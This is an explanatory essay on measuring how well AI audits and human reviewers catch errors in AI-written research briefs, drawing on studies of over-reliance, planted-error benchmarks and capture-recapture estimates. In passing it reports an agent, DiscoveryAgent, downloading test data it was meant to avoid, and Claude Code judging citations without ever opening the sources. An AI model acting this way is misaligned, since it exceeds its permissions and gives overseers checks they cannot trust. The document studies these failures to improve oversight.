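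A saved record helps less if nobody has organised it. When the researchers ran the same test on two other systems, the auditors did worse even with the records. One alteration raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors caught it, because the true value was not in the data summary but in another file that the summary pointed to. In another report, the alteration removed a warning that the system had used the same data to choose its model and to test it. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence was spread over several experiments.

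The 0.965 probably overstates how well an auditor would do on ordinary errors. Queen and colleagues altered the claims after the research had finished, so the record still contained the correct version of each one. But many real errors are in the record itself. An auditor who compared claim 14 with a mistaken note about the 60% would find nothing wrong. Queen and colleagues say that the test measures how well auditors detect errors in research records, not whether the science is correct.

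Their case studies include some errors that nobody planted. In one run, the audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers went back to an earlier saved state, blocked the download and reran the rest. In another run, an audit showed that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so the round's conclusion made no biological sense.

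### The test with eight reviewers

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an audit agent helps people. They planted 36 errors in a paper about another DiscoveryAgent run, leaving out the most obvious ones and those a person could hardly find in an hour. Eight machine-learning researchers, randomly divided into two groups of four, each had an hour to look for them.

| | With the audit agent | Without it |
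|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper, code, research record and audit agent | Paper and code |
| AI tools | Audit agent | Forbidden |
| Findings per person | 8.25 | 5.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 3.50 | 0.25 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 14 of 33 | 1 of 21 |

The abstract of *DiscoveryAgent* describes this as 14 times as many valid errors. That ratio depends on a single hit, because an average of 0.25 among four people means one person found one error. A second hit in that group would have halved the ratio to seven. Even with the audit agent, reviewers found fewer than 10% of the planted errors on average. The test doesn't establish how many of their 19 unmatched findings were real errors of another kind rather than false alarms.

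The test also changed two things at once, since one group had the research record and an AI system to search it, and the other had neither. The difference between the groups could come from the record, the AI, or both. Separating these effects would have required two more groups, one with an AI system but only the paper and code, and one with the record but no AI. The comparison group was also an unrealistic baseline because it was forbidden to use AI, whereas a reviewer today could paste the paper into a chatbot.

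One advantage of an audit agent over a printed list of flags is that it can reconsider a flag when the reviewer disputes it. In one participant's session, the agent reported a numerical error, the participant pointed to a figure that seemed to support the paper's number, and the agent withdrew its objection after distinguishing the two quantities involved.

### Whether people check less after an AI verdict

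Several experiments suggest that people check less, at least outside the places the AI mentions. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of programs with planted defects. Some started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a review, presented as AI-written, that listed every planted defect. Developers who started from a GPT-4 review kept 89% of its points, and those given either kind of review mostly looked at the places it mentioned. The GPT-4 reviews helped them find more of the minor defects but not more of the serious ones. Neither kind of review saved time, because the developers still had to check each point.

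*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) found something similar with speech transcripts. In one version of the correction interface, the odds that people changed an error were 2.64 times as high if the software had highlighted it. But highlighting hardly changed the total reduction in errors, which suggests that people paid less attention to the rest of the text.

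The form of the help matters a great deal. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three relevant passages, and a third had an explanation from "a different AI". Because the study gives both the overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted, the share of *wrong* answers that each group accepted can be estimated:

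wrong answers accepted = (all answers accepted − accuracy + 30%) / (2 × 30%)

| Help | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, even though the explanations badly affected error detection. People with an explanation accepted nearly all the right answers, which made up for the wrong ones they accepted. Showing only passages did less harm, but by the same calculation, people who saw only passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for those with the full article. The full text seemed to work best for answers that summarised several parts of an article.

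The experiment puts AI explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, while an honest verifier would object to many of the wrong answers. But the result is a good estimate of what happens when a verifier mistakenly passes a claim and explains why.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant intended to give correct answers. The Google DeepMind study used 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. For the 280 sentences on which the fact-checking AI was least confident, the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, with about 72 people in each group. Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved people's accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence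 and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A confidence score didn't prevent this. A verdict with a score such as "low (65%)" also led people to rely on it too much, while a verdict alone had no statistically significant effect on overreliance. Once the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate.

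*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found less harm on 122 questions where a model was unsure. Seeing the model's leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and didn't change it significantly when the model was wrong. Even so, people who saw a wrong answer adopted it more often than not.

An audit can also show the reviewer the case for and against a claim. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a GPT-4 model that they knew was usually right. Reading arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In Jain and colleagues' study, showing people two opposing AI arguments avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right. An audit might therefore reserve this format for disputed claims, like the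 one about the lamp posts.

Highlighting has mixed effects too. In *HoT* (2025), highlighted facts helped people judge AI answers about 15 seconds faster, but also made them more inclined to believe the answers. *The Performance--Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) reversed the labels on 10 of 20 highlighted texts. Readers answered 78.6% of quiz questions correctly on those 10, significantly fewer than on the 10 with correct labels, though the two sets contained different texts.

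### Whether expertise protects reviewers

Many of these participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance in nine studies and none in four. Those four all used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, so some of the over-reliance may come from participants who had no reason to care.

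Expertise gives only partial protection, however. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A council official has a strong reason to get a $2 million decision right but may know little about street lighting.

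*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestion if the correction took extra work. An audit report can reduce that work by linking directly to the relevant page and offering a replacement sentence.

The audit report also shouldn't open with a reassuring error rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial drafts in which 30% of the figures were wrong. When the instructions gave the error rate as 3%, it looked up 7.2 fewer figures per draft. This isn't direct evidence about people, but it matters if a second model reviews the brief after the first audit.

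### Dividing the reviewer's time

The check of the invented brief raised 12 flags, six of which were correct, and missed two of the eight faulty claims. Suppose the official needs 10 minutes to check each claim. There are three obvious ways to use the time.

| Plan | Time | Effect on the invented brief |
|---|---|---|
| Check only the flags | 120 minutes | Confirms up to six faults, but cannot find the other two |
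| Check the flags and seven random passed claims | 190 minutes | 44% chance of including at least one missed fault |
| Read the brief for 30 minutes, then open the audit and check the flags | 150 minutes | May find missed faults, depending on what the official knows |

The 44% comes from the chance that neither of the two missed faults is among the seven claims drawn from the 28 that passed:

1 − (21 × 20) / (28 × 27) ≈ 44%

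Checking only the flags takes the least effort per fault found, but it relies on the audit having missed nothing important. Jain and colleagues' figures show that this can be risky. Their AI was right about 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences and 60.5% of the 280 it was uncertain about, which means it made about 111 errors in the uncertain sentences and about 125 in the other 1,638. Having people review only the uncertain sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when they also saw the AI's evidence, but left the other 125 or so errors unchecked.

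A random sample is useful mainly because it gives a rough estimate of how many errors the audit missed and ensures that the official still reads sources that no flag points to. It is a slow way to find individual errors. For a brief this short, a sensible sample would include every passed claim that the conclusion depends on, plus a few others drawn at random.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it. This supports having the official read the brief before the audit, when they can note which claims seem doubtful without the audit's flags directing their attention elsewhere. But the official would still be relying on the brief, which is also an AI's work. In Recchia and colleagues' other study, people who saw a GPT-4 answer and then researched the question online became more confident in the answer even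 when it was wrong. To depend less on the brief, the official could first read the auditor's checklist of what the brief should cover.

None of these experiments compared the three plans directly, so any choice involves some judgment. For the council, a reasonable order would be:

1. Read the request and the brief, and mark the claims that matter most or look doubtful.
2. For those claims, read the source passages before seeing the audit's verdicts.
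3. Open the audit report and work through its flags, starting with the costs.
4. Check a few random claims that passed.

The second step is worth doing for perhaps five or six claims, including both prices and the lights' payback period. Doing it for all 40 would leave little time for anything else. A theoretical model in *Queue & AI* (2026) predicts that overloaded reviewers will let more medium-risk drafts through without scrutiny, so a long list of minor flags could do harm even if every flag is correct.

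The official's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review was thorough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI coding agents whose work contained hidden defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they noticed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but their confidence was not a reliable sign of which had happened. They may have spent some of the extra time dealing with the defect after finding it. When the official signs off the brief, the council would therefore learn more from a list of the claims checked and the passages opened than from a statement that everything looks right.

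## Measuring how many errors the checks catch

A list of checked claims shows the council what somebody looked at, but not how many errors got through. Nobody can work that out from one ordinary brief, because the total number of errors in it is unknown. An organisation that orders briefs regularly can test its audit in four ways.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors in checked briefs | Recall for each kind of planted error | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
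| Have experts label the claims in a sample of real briefs | Recall and precision on real errors | Errors that the experts also miss |
| Recheck a random sample of passed claims | The share of passed claims that are wrong | Anything the brief leaves out |
| Compare the findings of two independent reviewers | A rough total that includes errors neither found | Errors that neither reviewer is able to see |

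*To Err Is Human* (2025) combines planted errors with human labels to test a checker for AI papers. People judged each of the checker's 316 flags to measure its precision. To measure recall, the researchers planted six errors in each of 15 copies of papers and ran the checker three times on every copy. The human labels are necessary because a flag on an unaltered sentence could be either a false alarm or a real error in the original paper.

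### Planting errors and labelling claims

Testers start with briefs that a person has already checked and make several copies of each, planting only a few errors in each copy. In a corrected version of the invented brief, they could change the neighbouring town's 38% saving to 60%, cite the 2016 lighting guidance, delete a footnote, or remove a paragraph on maintenance. They also keep an unaltered copy to measure false alarms. A second person confirms that each change really is an error, and a detection counts only if the check flags the error for the right reason.

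Huang and colleagues based their planted errors on a pilot study of real model failures. Some errors were in collecting sources, such as an invented reference. Others were in analysis, such as reversing cause and effect, or in generalisation, such as dropping a qualifier. They planted the errors by altering sentences from real research reports, so their method is a good model for testing checks on briefs.

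About a quarter of the claims each specialist labelled were hidden tests with known answers. The specialists knew that full pay depended on passing, but scored only 60.8% when working alone. An organisation should therefore include hidden tests like these before treating expert labels as the truth. Expert labels are also expensive, since the dataset of 944 claims took over 400 hours of expert time.

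### A benchmark of 3,365 planted errors

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted 3,365 errors in 74 scientific papers from eight fields for *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (June 2026). Gemini 3 Flash wrote the altered passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 discarded those that looked like typing mistakes or weren't errors. The strongest models reviewed 24 of the papers.

| Kind of error | Example | GPT-5.5, one prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | Reviewer3 |
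|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Calling a p-value of 0.20 strong evidence | 67.0% | 85.2% | 35.4% |
| False claim | Saying that a higher prediction error is better | 67.0% | 83.3% | 28.1% |
| Faulty reasoning | A proof that assumes its own conclusion | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Local change to the mathematics | A plus sign changed to a minus | 45.8% | 47.3% | 18.8% |
| All errors | | 59.8% | 71.6% | 26.5% |

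OpenAIReview comes from a University of Chicago lab, not from OpenAI. It reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary, which seems to help it find errors that depend on distant parts of the paper. Six models running in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors. The figures in the row for faulty reasoning are the least certain, because few of the planted errors were of that kind and the paper's introduction gives different figures, 36.8% and 68.4%, for what seems to be the same comparison.

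The median paper had 46 planted errors, far more than a checked brief should have. That puts tools like Reviewer3 at a disadvantage, because they make only five to ten comments on each paper. One of the researchers also checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and found that 33 were valid, two weren't errors and five were ambiguous, so even a perfect reviewer might not score 100%.

The benchmark doesn't grade the planted errors by severity or measure precision. The closest evidence on false alarms comes from user votes on a public version of OpenAIReview running on Claude Opus 4.6. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A model sorted the disliked comments by likely reason and classed 109 as false alarms and 63 as correct points that the paper's author had dismissed. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so we can't tell from these votes what share of all comments were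 wrong.

### A benchmark with severity levels and false alarms

*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, from November 2026, uses fewer planted errors but measures both. It uses 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all newer than the training data of the models tested. Each paper has an unaltered copy and three altered ones, usually with four errors each: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one general error. There are 177 errors in the astrophysics papers and 180 in the machine learning papers.

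Each kind of error has three levels of severity. A subtle citation error might slightly change a figure quoted from another paper. A clear one might drop a condition, and a blatant one might reverse the cited paper's conclusion. These are the average detection rates, excluding two systems that found almost nothing.

| Kind of error | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
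|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

Subtle general errors were easier to find than clear ones because many of the subtle ones were typing mistakes or repeated words. The citation row matters most for briefs and has the lowest detection rates. Even when a sentence reversed its source's finding, the average system missed the error about three-quarters of the time in astrophysics and half the time in machine learning.

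The two systems with the highest totals were GPT-5.5 with almost 6,000 words of instructions, and Skepthical, the researchers' own system.

| | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation errors found | 46.7% | 18.2% | 53.3% | 57.8% |
| All errors found | 70.6% | 61.3% | 76.7% | 81.1% |
| Flags on unaltered copies judged clearly false | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 13.0% |

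Skepthical must download and read cited papers before judging the claims it selects. Anthropic's agent Claude Code could also have downloaded them but, according to its logs, never did. It found only 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. An audit should therefore require the verifier to open the source, not just allow it to.

In machine learning, fetching papers did not clearly help, apparently because the models' training had already covered much of the literature. A brief about one town's street lights is more like the astrophysics case, because no model's training is likely to have covered a neighbouring town's energy report.

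The false-alarm rates leave out flags that the judges couldn't settle and any that a program had already set aside as unclear, so they may be less reassuring than they look. The judges agreed with each other much less about general false alarms (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58) than about detections (0.90 to 0.93). Mathematical flags were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% false in machine learning across the stronger systems.

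### Planted errors and natural ones

An audit may find planted errors much more easily than an assistant's own errors. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a system that withholds doubtful answers from a model that queries databases. The system withheld 70–90% of answers in which researchers had planted errors that only a judge model could catch, but only 43.7% of answers the model got wrong on its own. Even the 70–90% figure overstates how well the system detects planted errors, because it also withheld at least a third of the correct answers before researchers altered them.

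In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between planted and real errors in scientific papers. Their review system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, detected more than 70% of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims. It found 16% to 26% of the real errors that had led authors to withdraw their papers, depending on how closely its comment had to match the stated reason. Part of the gap is probably because the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, while the system was built for machine learning, and because some authors gave only a vague reason for withdrawing.

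Planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones because they clash with the text around them. Human raters read a sample of the contradictions that Teo and colleagues planted, and thought 34% didn't follow smoothly from the neighbouring sentences. A natural error often fits its surroundings because the assistant wrote the sentences around it from the same mistaken note.

Test designers can also make planted errors harder to find than natural ones. *FLAWS* (2025) used a model to filter out errors that a reviewing model would be likely to find more than about 20% of the time, and Litvak wrote subtler errors after models found the first set too easily. Recall therefore depends partly on how hard the designer made the test. It can show whether a new version of an audit does better than the old one on the same errors, but not how many errors remain in a new brief.

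Scientific papers are also an imperfect stand-in for briefs. A paper presents its own evidence, so a reviewer can find many errors by comparing one part with another or redoing the mathematics. A brief mostly reports other people's work, and the evidence against a false sentence is often on another website. Neither benchmark contains planted examples of invented references, superseded sources or unanswered questions. These are among the main faults that auditors look for in briefs, so an organisation has to test for them itself.

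### Two reviewers and the invented brief

Suppose ten of the invented brief's 40 claims are faulty (earlier examples assumed eight). Reviewer A finds six of them and reviewer B finds five. Three of the claims they find are the same, so together they find eight. They also flag three sound claims.

Recall: 8 / 10 = 80%

Precision: 8 / 11 ≈ 73%

Faulty claims among those not flagged: 2 / 29 ≈ 6.9%

In practice, nobody would know that there were ten faulty claims. Once someone had confirmed the flags, the auditor would know only that A found six, B found five and both found three. In 1975 the mathematician George Pólya suggested a way to estimate the total from such counts, as Klazar (2025) explains in *Cardinalities in proofreading*:

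total errors ≈ 6 × 5 / 3 = 10

A found three of the five errors that B found, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all the errors, the total is ten, because A found six. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

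Chapman's version of the formula corrects for small counts:

(6 + 1) × (5 + 1) / (3 + 1) − 1 = 9.5

With numbers this small, the usual margin of error runs from about 6 to 13 errors. The reviewers have already found eight, so anywhere from none to five could remain.

The flags need confirming first because false alarms seldom overlap, so they inflate the estimate. If nobody had removed the three false alarms, and two came from A and one from B, the estimate would be 8 × 6 / 3 = 16.

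Shared blind spots instead make the estimated number of faulty claims too low. Suppose two of the 29 unflagged claims seemed sound but rest on superseded guidance, and both reviewers have only the old edition. The brief then has 12 faulty claims, but the reviewers' counts are still six, five and three, so the estimate stays at ten. True recall is 67%, and four of the 29 unflagged claims are faulty.

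The estimate is also too low if some errors are easier for everyone to find. If A and B had four errors in common instead of three, they would have found only seven of the original ten between them, and the estimate would be 6 × 5 / 4 = 7.5. The closer agreement would look reassuring, but three errors would remain instead of two.

AI reviewers often share blind spots. For Claude and GPT-5.4 in Song's experiment, the formula gives an estimate of 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102 errors, but Song had planted 150. In Kohli's test of nine judges on 1,000 items, all nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

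The estimate itself gives no sign of this problem. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. When simulated losses affected records independently, the 95% margin of error contained the true number about 95% of the time. When losses were a fifth higher for actions that one log couldn't record, the margin contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it had hardly widened. It is safer to treat an overlap estimate as a probable minimum than as the number of errors in the brief.

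None of these figures includes the missing answer on maintenance costs, because it isn't one of the 40 claims. Counting it as an eleventh fault in the original example would lower recall to 8 out of 11. Gaps should have their own count, based on the checklist of what the brief should cover.

### Rechecking claims that passed

Rechecking passed claims doesn't require two independent reviewers, but one brief is too small a sample. Pooling briefs solves this. Suppose the council has 20 similar briefs with 800 claims in all. The audit raised 220 flags, of which 160 were right, and passed the other 580 claims. Someone rechecks 200 of those at random and finds 14 wrong, or 7%. Applied to all 580, that is about 41 missed errors:

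recall ≈ 160 / (160 + 41) ≈ 80%

The 7% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so recall could be anywhere from 72% to 89%. A careless recheck would distort the recall estimate further. For example, a person who wrongly rejected 3% of the sound claims would add about six false errors to the 14.

The person should also look beyond the cited sources, because claims like the one about the 2016 guidance would otherwise pass again. If the sample favours important claims, the auditor has to record each claim's chance of selection and correct for it. This method is probably the best choice for an organisation that can use only one of the four, because it measures real errors that assistants made and the audit missed.

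### Setting the threshold for a flag

Many verifiers can score how likely a claim is to be wrong, and the organisation chooses the score at which a claim is flagged. It can set this threshold with the rule that OpenAI's code reviewer follows, which weighs what a correct flag saves against the time spent on checking and false alarms. This works only if the scores match real frequencies. A model with 90% confidence in its answers may be right 70% of the time, so the auditor should compare its scores with labelled claims. The auditor can also skip the scores and compare the total loss at different settings. Here are three possible settings for the invented brief with ten faulty claims, if each false alarm wastes 15 minutes.

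| Setting | Errors missed | False alarms | Loss if a missed error costs 1 hour | Loss if it costs 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 1 | 315 minutes | 1,515 minutes |
| Middle | 2 | 3 | 165 minutes | 645 minutes |
| Loose | 1 | 12 | 240 minutes | 480 minutes |

The loose setting catches one more error than the middle one but raises nine more false alarms. It is worth using only if missing an error would do more harm than losing the 135 minutes that nine false alarms take up. It would suit the price of the lights but not a minor background detail.

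Changing the model's instructions, like changing a threshold, can trade errors caught against false flags. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports that GPT-5.5 with a 471-word prompt found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics, but 17.1% of its flags on unaltered copies were false. With much longer instructions, it found 61.3% of the errors and the share of false flags fell to 3.4%. In machine learning, however, the longer instructions did better on both measures, so any setting is worth testing on the organisation's own briefs.

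The test also needs repeating if the briefs improve. Suppose only two of the 40 claims were faulty, and the same audit still caught 80% of errors and wrongly flagged 10% of sound claims. Its precision would fall from 73% to about 30%.

### Testing the judge model

Models often act as judges in both the audit and these tests. One may decide whether a source supports a claim, and another whether a flag matches a planted error. To find each judge's two error rates, a person should label a sample of its cases without seeing its verdicts, as with a citation verifier.

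Teo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as the judge, and it recognised 86.8% of the cases in which their system had correctly found a planted contradiction. If the judge never credited the system with finding an error it had missed, a measured recall of 70% would mean a true recall of about 81%. On unaltered papers, the judge correctly answered 99.9% of the time that the review had found no planted error, but this is an easy test because those papers contain none. A harder test would use comments that object to the right passage for the wrong reason.

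In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, one of the researchers checked 132 of the judges' decisions on a single paper and agreed with 127. In the other five, the judges had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, which raised the measured detection rate from 31.1% to 34.8%. Nobody checked the false-alarm verdicts, on which the judges agreed least.

Adding more judge models can't replace human labels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases in which another kind of judging model had been confidently wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

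Human labels also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a comparison with one fallible person measures agreement with that person, not accuracy. Having a second person label part of the sample shows how much the labels vary.

A judge's error rates can also change with the system it is judging. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found this when the same judges assessed successive versions of coding agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rates for one agent apply to another. The council should therefore retest its judge whenever it changes the judge or the research assistant. With 100 labels, a measured accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so it makes sense to keep adding labels from new briefs while both models stay the same.
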